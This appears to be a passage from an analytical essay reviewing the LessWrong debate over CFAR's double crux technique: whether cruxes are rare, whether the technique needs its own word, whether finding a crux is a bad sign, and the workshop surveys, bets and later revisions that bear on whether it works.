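Sabien said that these steps overlapped with double crux by about 85%, and that CFAR's class already pointed people towards them. Thrasymachus put the overlap at 25%, counting only the first step. The other three don't require either person to have a crux, or the two to share one, and the definition of a double crux doesn't include considering resilience. Much of the gap between the estimates comes from what each of them counted. Thrasymachus took the technique to be finding the shared statement, which is what the "How to play" section of *Double Crux* is about. Sabien also counted the advice around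 it, such as to do whatever seems useful at the time.

Dan thought the philosophers' method missed that people looking for cruxes are mainly trying to change their own minds, and that they know much better than the other person what would do so. Discussing the moral argument is very close to a conversation about cruxes if the atheist asks to discuss it because it might shift the atheist's own view, but not if the theist brings it up for that reason. Vaniver had a related worry that the second step, "offer your strongest considerations", is, taken literally, an instruction to argue like a lawyer, and that good philosophers avoid this only because of a skill that the list leaves out.

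Dan is right that the list doesn't specify whose credence the third step is about. The list also leaves out operationalizing, the second of CFAR's five steps. Tyre later attributed about 60% of the power of double crux to operationalizing or being specific, and estimated that about half of disagreements disappear once people do it. That suggests a gap in the philosophers' method, but it also supports Thrasymachus's argument, because people can be specific without looking for a crux.

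Thrasymachus's evidence for the philosophers was weak. When a commenter asked for examples of philosophers who had changed their views in a major way after discussion, he said he had no exact example, since philosophers usually credit arguments and not conversations. He offered Ludwig Wittgenstein, who rejected much of his own early work and thanked the economist Piero Sraffa for the most important ideas in his later book. His only other evidence was his own experience of people he admired, and CFAR's instructors could cite the same kind of evidence for double crux.

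### Does it need its own word?

Thrasymachus thought rationalists already had too much jargon that puts off outsiders without expressing any difficult idea. He said that "look for key considerations" explains the point of double crux better than its name does, and that everyone understands the phrase. He granted that "crux" is shorter than "strong consideration".

CFAR's instructors thought the short word "crux" was useful. Tyre said spreading the term was the most important function of the double crux class, and Dan thought a one-syllable label made people more likely to look for cruxes. Dan described two people arguing about whether a higher top rate of tax would make the rich hide money offshore, even though the answer wouldn't change either person's view. They discuss it because it sounds important, but they can drop it if one of them asks, "Is that a crux for you?"

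That question is useful, but you can ask it without the word "crux". Dan suggested asking whether your view would be the same in a world where the rich hid their money and a world where they didn't. The word can also mislead. Another LessWrong commenter disliked being asked "what's your crux?" because it implies that you ought to have exactly one, when it's normal to have several, or none that you can easily state.

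### Is finding a crux a bad sign?

Thrasymachus's most serious charge was that looking for cruxes could make people reason worse. He thought that if careful people seldom have cruxes on difficult topics, you should be alarmed to find that you have one, because it means an important belief of yours depends on a single point that an ordinary conversation might change your mind about. He thought you should then check whether experts agree that the question depends on that point.

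Suppose two people agree that the right top rate of tax depends entirely on whether a rise would bring in more revenue. Double crux encourages them to settle that question and move on. They look up the evidence, agree about revenue, and so agree about the tax. They are now more confident, but they are still ignoring everything else that economists think matters. Settling a crux doesn't correct how much weight people give to each piece of evidence. In Thrasymachus's experience, able people mostly disagree about that weight and agree about which way the evidence points.

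This argument works better for theories than for plans. Dan's other example was Melissa, who wants to start a company making gizmos. She should start it only if she can make them cheaply enough and enough people will pay for them. Each condition is a crux because the business needs both, and it would be odd for her to be alarmed at discovering this.

Ozymandias, another LessWrong user, connected the charge to a distinction from *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In sequence thinking, you break a decision into key questions, make your best guess at each, and accept the conclusion those guesses jointly imply. In cluster thinking, you work out what to do from each of several perspectives, then weigh the conclusions, limiting the influence of any that are very uncertain.

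Karnofsky compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help humanity to colonize space. A sequence thinker can apply several large discounts for uncertainty to the space charity and still choose it because the imagined benefit is so large. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, but also considers that the vaccine charity is better run, has expert support and belongs to a class of charities with a better record.

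Ozymandias worried that double crux would push people towards sequence thinking, so that they felt obliged to change their minds whenever one important step failed. Karnofsky's essay gives this worry some support. He argues that cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions, because one badly wrong guess can ruin a sequence. He also describes intelligent cluster thinkers who give a single unconvincing reason when asked for their reasons. He suspects that they are weighing many things and can only report one of the heavier ones. If you ask such a person for a crux, they may name a consideration that wouldn't change their mind if it turned out to be false.

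But Karnofsky also thought, as he wrote in the essay, that sequence thinking was better for discussion and reflection, because it makes assumptions explicit so that other people can challenge them, and that the world needed more of it. GiveWell used it heavily while investigating charities and less when making the final choice. Double crux could be useful in the same way if people looked for cruxes during a discussion and then weighed all the considerations again before reaching a conclusion.

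Another user, dxu, noticed that Ozymandias seemed to be looking for the crux of the debate about cruxes. Ozymandias replied that one important disagreement needn't be the only one. Ozymandias said that if Sabien came to accept that cluster thinking was better, he would wonder why CFAR's classes went so well, and wouldn't simply conclude that he had been wrong about double crux. Sabien said this described him accurately.

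A commenter who shared many of Thrasymachus's worries didn't think the technique did this kind of damage. The commenter argued that ordinary conversation already encourages people to hold their beliefs badly, and that double crux was unlikely to make things worse by accident. In the conversations this person had seen, people tended to start by defending a position as a single block, but their stated beliefs became much more web-like once they began looking for cruxes. This is only one observer's impression, but it is plausible, because to say whether you'd change your mind if some point were false, you have to think about what else supports your belief, and you may find quite a lot.

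## Does the technique work, and how would anyone know?

Looking for cruxes could help people disagree better even if cruxes are rare and the concept is muddled. CFAR's instructors believed they had seen this happen many times, and these experiences seem to have convinced them more than any argument about belief webs. Thrasymachus thought these experiences shouldn't convince anyone, including the instructors.

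### What is supposed to work?

Thrasymachus accused the technique's defenders of recommending a specific procedure but, when someone criticizes it, defending a collection of good habits that nobody disputes, such as collaborating and being willing to change your mind. He thought the right comparison was between people who only have these habits and people who also search for cruxes, and he expected the first group to have better discussions.

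Sabien replied that searching for cruxes might make the habits take hold. In his experience, telling people to be curious and open-minded didn't work, but they behaved that way when he gave them cruxes to look for. He compared this to an experiment on breathing. People breathe oddly if they know you are studying their breath, so you give them sums to do and measure their breathing while they work. He accepted that this left CFAR open to the complaint that it was teaching the wrong thing.

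He also thought it unfair to compare an afternoon's lesson with the skill of philosophers who had practised for thousands of hours. Double crux took one to four hours to learn, and he thought it could make people something like a quarter as good as those philosophers. A martial arts seminar that got half its students to blue belt in an afternoon would be exciting, he said, even if it left the other half confused and black belts could still do better. Anyone proposing a replacement for double crux would have to show that it:

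- takes 30–60 minutes to explain and another 30–60 to practise;
- sticks in people's minds, so that they want to go on using it;
- gives them perhaps 5–25% of the philosophers' skill;
- does all this for more than a third of the people who try it.

Sabien believed double crux already met this standard. He may have been right, but the last two conditions require a way to measure how well people disagree, and CFAR didn't have one.

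Thrasymachus accepted that a poor way to hold a discussion could still be good practice for discussions, as scales are for music, but he didn't see why searching for something rare would be good practice. He said he would have written more about teaching if he had known it was CFAR's main claim. Sabien thought CFAR might never have published the claim before, and warned that his colleagues might not agree with it. Thrasymachus also noticed that the teaching defence makes the technique harder for outsiders to test. If it only has to help people who learned it properly at a workshop, bad reports from people who learned it online don't count, which leaves only reports from the instructors and their students.

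Even if a class works, it may not work for the reason its teachers give. Thrasymachus knew this problem from public health. Schools of psychotherapy with incompatible theories seem to get similar results, perhaps no better than a sympathetic listener would get. One reader of Sabien's original exposition had similarly suspected that double crux might help mainly by giving two people something to work at other than winning. If so, many other tasks might work just as well.

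### Twenty minutes at a workshop

Sabien accused critics of ignoring several hundred workshop participants. The total is well over a thousand if you include short courses at conferences. But one commenter had never heard that CFAR had so much data, and Sabien conceded that he had wrongly assumed everyone knew. These numbers count the people who were taught the technique and don't measure how many disagreements it resolved. Sabien's impression was that the people it had helped far outnumbered those who doubted it or struggled with it, and CFAR had kept teaching it while dropping other classes.

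Dan gave more specific numbers. At the end of the class, participants paired off, found something they disagreed about, and tried to double crux for about 20 minutes while a few staff members walked around helping. On a short form afterward, 49% of 124 people said that they and their partner had found a double crux, and the others answered "no", "sort of" or "almost". The average rating for the value of the conversation was 7.82 out of 10, with 8.08 among those who said they had found a double crux and 7.56 among the rest.

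That half-point gap is small. Dan didn't report how much individual ratings varied, but if their standard deviation was two points, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. Partners also rated the same conversation, so there were fewer independent results than participants.

The form also asked how easy it had been to find an interesting disagreement, and this mattered about twice as much. People who had found one easily, meaning that they answered 7 or more out of 10, rated the conversation at 8.14. The others rated it at 7.08. Dan also gave the average for people who had both an easy topic and a double crux, which is enough to work out the other three combinations:

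| Average value of the conversation | Found a double crux | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Found a disagreement easily | 8.4 (43 people) | 7.9 (43 people) |
| Had difficulty finding one | 7.4 (18 people) | 6.8 (20 people) |

People with a good topic and no double crux were happier with their conversation than people with a double crux and a poor topic. This fits Raemon's complaint that rationalists who wanted to practise had trouble finding anything to disagree about. You wouldn't expect this result if finding a double crux were the main source of the value.

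The survey also can't show whether the technique caused any of this. Everyone in it had just taken the class, so there was no comparison group. Two curious people who spend 20 minutes on an interesting disagreement might well rate the conversation 7.8 without any technique. People who enjoyed a conversation may also be more likely to say they found what the instructor told them to look for.

### The divided class

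CFAR once made a comparison at a workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the participants in the usual way, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations aimed at the truth go wrong and what a good one would be like. When the participants later tried to resolve real intellectual disagreements, the double crux group did noticeably better.

This comparison is the most relevant evidence CFAR offered, because it tests Sabien's claim that giving people cruxes to look for works better than telling them about good habits. But Sabien reported it in one paragraph of a comment and didn't say how many people took part, how CFAR divided them or who judged the results. The two groups also had different teachers.

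Sabien himself pointed out another problem, which was that nobody had told his half of the class to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or specific predictions, as the double crux group had learned to do. He considered this a side issue, but it looks more serious because Tyre later credited much of the technique's power to being specific. The double crux group may have done better because they were specific, and you can teach people to be specific without mentioning cruxes. Thrasymachus found the comparison interesting and regretted that it had come out only deep in a comment thread.

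### Examples in public

People usually cited one of two public examples of double crux. In the first, Sarah Constantin described double cruxing with John Salvatier about whether the rationalist intellectual community was worth much. Thrasymachus struggled to find a double crux in her account. Most of the conversation seemed to be about whether Salvatier's own project was making progress, and Thrasymachus doubted that this would settle the question for either of them. Even if Constantin decided the project was going well, she could still think one good project was too little for a whole community to have produced. Salvatier could still think the community was a good place to start his next project if he decided this one was going badly.

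The other was a written exchange between Raemon and a user called gjm, which Raemon presented as an actual example of double crux. Dan recommended the lists of cruxes the two had written. Thrasymachus admired how they conducted the discussion, but believed that what they called cruxes were just considerations they thought were important. He admitted he might be seeing what he wanted to see.

People who tried the technique without an instructor had mixed results. A meetup in Chicago reported moderate success. Pairs there spent about 15 minutes on a first double crux before the conversations mostly broke down. Another group practised on imagined disagreements and got stuck on organ donation, because they all favoured it and couldn't think of a reason not to. This fits Sabien's view that written instructions alone were unlikely to be enough.

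### Satisfied customers

Thrasymachus thought that nearly all of this evidence had the same faults. CFAR's staff had invented the technique and were judging their own work, and good results helped them raise money. Participants had often spent thousands of dollars on fees and travel, and wouldn't want to feel foolish. They had also spent several days with entertaining instructors and people like themselves, and enjoying that could make every class seem more useful than it was.

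Thrasymachus compared CFAR's position to that of complementary medicine, which has millions of satisfied customers but does no better than placebo in well-run trials. He granted that double crux didn't conflict with known physics and hadn't failed any trials, unlike some of those treatments. But he argued that when a programme has only this kind of support, it usually doesn't work. He thought the experience of CFAR's instructors was poor evidence even for them, and that they should discount it as we expect a chiropractor who knows about these biases to discount the recoveries he has seen.

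Sabien first challenged critics to say outright that CFAR was lying or that participants felt pressured to give good reports. He later added that both were reasonable suspicions. Thrasymachus answered that these biases can operate without anyone being dishonest, and that an organization founded to teach people about bias should have been the first to see this.

The comparison with chiropractic holds on the most important point, which is that an instructor can't see how the conversation would have gone without the technique. Just as backs often get better without treatment, friendly people who have paid to attend a rationality workshop often sort out their disagreements without it. The comparison is a bit unfair in one way, because an instructor can watch two people stop repeating themselves and agree on what to look up, which is more direct than guessing why someone's back feels better.

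### Declining a demonstration

Sabien said that none of the sceptics had accepted the instructors' offers to try double crux with them and record the result for others. He said he would think much less of the technique if four good sceptics, including Thrasymachus, tried his version and all said it had added nothing.

Thrasymachus declined, reasoning that if the reports of many people hadn't persuaded him, one more shouldn't, even his own. He also thought a failure wouldn't show much, because a good technique could easily fail with one particular person.

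Thrasymachus's reasoning works for a private trial, but Sabien was proposing a public record. Readers could have checked the transcript to see whether the two had found a double crux and whether it changed either one's view, just as Thrasymachus had done with Constantin's account. The transcript would also have been the kind of public example he had complained was lacking.

### Bets on CFAR's evaluation

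Thrasymachus also backed his doubts with money. CFAR was about to publish a report on its effect on the world, and he offered £100 to the first person to show that the report contained an objective measure, such as a change in income or an outside assessor's rating of a conversation. He offered 3 to 1 that CFAR would produce no peer-reviewed research in psychology or a related field within 24 months. If a study passed peer review, he offered 4 to 1 that it would find no significant benefit on an objective outcome chosen in advance.

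The commenter who shared many of Thrasymachus's worries thought the bet on peer review was slightly fake, because publishing in a good psychology journal might take 300 hours of pointless bureaucracy. The commenter also tentatively suspected that the argument was partly about credentials, and that Thrasymachus distrusted CFAR because it lacked the standing of a journal or a philosophy department. But when the commenter suggested that someone like Karnofsky, Shulman or the AI researcher Paul Christiano judge the quality of the data instead, Thrasymachus agreed at once. He still required an objective measure chosen in advance, as he would if he cared more about bias than prestige.

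He had some reason to expect little from CFAR's report. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys 2015) had compared 135 participants' answers shortly before a CFAR workshop with their answers about a year later. They reported being happier, more conscientious and more satisfied with their work, but their income and their results on tests of cognitive bias didn't change significantly. However, three of the four bias tests failed to detect a bias even before the workshop, so they couldn't have shown an improvement. The participants had attended by April 2015 and may never have learned double crux.

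The study had no control group, although CFAR had run a small randomized trial in 2012. Keys explained that a control group would have meant finding people who wanted to attend a workshop and keeping them away for a year. That is a good reason not to randomize whole workshops, but it doesn't apply to double crux, because you can compare two lessons in an afternoon, as the divided class showed. CFAR could have assigned people at random, taught both groups to be specific, and asked outsiders to rate recordings without knowing who had learned what.

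The new report appeared before the end of the year. CFAR (2017) had asked its alumni whether they were doing more good because of their contact with it. Staff then judged from the answers whether each person was on a high-impact path, whether it was better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. They counted 159 of 894 alumni as meeting all three conditions, though roughly half hadn't filled in the survey. They also interviewed 22 alumni and wrote profiles of them. The interviewers asked what people would be doing if they had never come across CFAR, partly to keep them from giving it credit out of politeness, a sensible precaution against one of the biases Thrasymachus had described.

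Thrasymachus was essentially right about the report, which included no outside ratings or performance tests and nothing about double crux. A determined challenger could have claimed the £100 by citing donations, which are about as objective a measure as income, since one way to qualify was to have given $5,000 more to effective charities than before. But donors could also qualify by planning to give 5% of their income, and CFAR's staff decided whether CFAR deserved the credit. Someone from CFAR later explained that the report had never been meant to cover all of the organization's measurements, and that CFAR was still collecting data like that in the 2015 study.

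The second bet ran until October 2019. In *Double Crux*, the handbook chapter that readers were still discussing in 2022, Sabien wrote that the attempt to apply the technique to disagreements of all kinds "has yet to receive formal study". Thrasymachus was therefore right about double crux, though he would have lost the bet if CFAR had published on anything else. Without a study of double crux, the third bet couldn't settle whether the technique works.

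In December 2019, CFAR's staff held a public question session, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. Ben Pace, a LessWrong user who had found CFAR's events valuable, worried that CFAR had partly given up the goals of science, because so little of what it learned reached the public in a form others could build on. One reply was that CFAR's work was more to help create scientists than to do science. Pace found this helpful but not sufficient. He couldn't tell from outside whether CFAR's discoveries were true, and he thought that people often find out whether their own ideas are true by making them checkable by others.

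### Can a pair invent a crux?

Two people who have just heard a lecture on double cruxes and have 20 minutes to find one may wrongly convince themselves that they have. They want to succeed, and it is easy to say that the answer to a question would change your mind when nobody is going to settle it soon. The survey couldn't detect this because it only recorded whether people thought they had found a double crux, and never checked whether settling it changed anyone's mind.

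The fourth step of CFAR's procedure, "Resonate", is a safeguard against false cruxes. The handbook chapter also allows for cases where a pair settle their crux and one of them finds that their view hasn't moved. Sabien counted this as progress, because the pair now understand each other better and may have discovered a reason they hadn't mentioned. That is reasonable as advice, but it makes the technique very hard to fault, since finding either a real crux or a false one counts in its favour.

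One reader of the chapter described a related problem from a discussion with several rationalists who practised double crux but knew no medicine. The question was something like whether a surgeon was operating correctly. The rationalists searched their existing beliefs for something testable when, in the reader's view, they should have opened a textbook. Thrasymachus had said much the same about amateurs discussing tax.

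### What Tyre came to think

Tyre told Thrasymachus in 2017 that most of the technique's value came from using its moves in ordinary conversation, such as asking what would change your own mind. By the time of *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre no longer endorsed the five published steps, valued the workshop class mainly for its vocabulary, and doubted that most participants learned to identify double cruxes in its 55 to 70 minutes.

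This makes the survey harder to interpret. If most people leave the class without the knack, many of the 49% who said they had found a double crux probably found something looser or had help from the staff. It also weakens Sabien's case for double crux as a quick start, though it doesn't quite contradict him, because he required the lesson to help only a third of the people who tried it. Tyre could teach the basic knack in about three hours, but was highly skeptical that most of the important skills could be taught except in person and more or less one-to-one.

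The version Tyre taught by then was simpler than the five steps. A facilitator restates one person's reason and asks whether that person would change their mind if it were false. If so, the facilitator asks whether the other person believes it, and whether they would change their mind if it were true. In Tyre's silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea, because it causes cancer. She would drop her objection if it didn't, and Alex, who loves tea, would give it up if it did. Real conversations were much slower. Tyre preferred to set aside at least four hours, and most of that time was spent calming people down and working out what they meant.

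Tyre still thought double crux might be the best method available in many common situations, especially when two people with strong gut feelings have to make a decision together. People often told Tyre that the habits mattered, not the framework. Tyre partly agreed, but described following a chain of double cruxes well as "like magic" and was sad to see people dismiss it.

### The spirit of double crux

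By 2022, CFAR's instructors were mostly relying on the spirit of double crux, which Tyre described as trying to learn and to change your own mind rather than to persuade someone else. You can do nearly all of it alone, by paraphrasing the other person, being specific, and checking whether each point they make would change your view.

This is close to what Thrasymachus predicted, but it also fits Sabien's view that beginners acquire the habits by looking for cruxes. Deciding between the two accounts requires knowing whether people who learn to look for cruxes end up with better habits than people who learn the habits directly. The divided class is the only evidence CFAR offered on that. According to Longterm Wiki, CFAR resumed its workshops in 2025 after a break, so it could test this again.

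One LessWrong user wanted people to master the formal rules of double crux before relaxing them. The user had noticed that people who treated the technique as a set of loose principles, sometimes including the user, slipped back into misunderstanding each other and forgetting that they might be wrong. The user thought that following the rules would have caught many of these mistakes.
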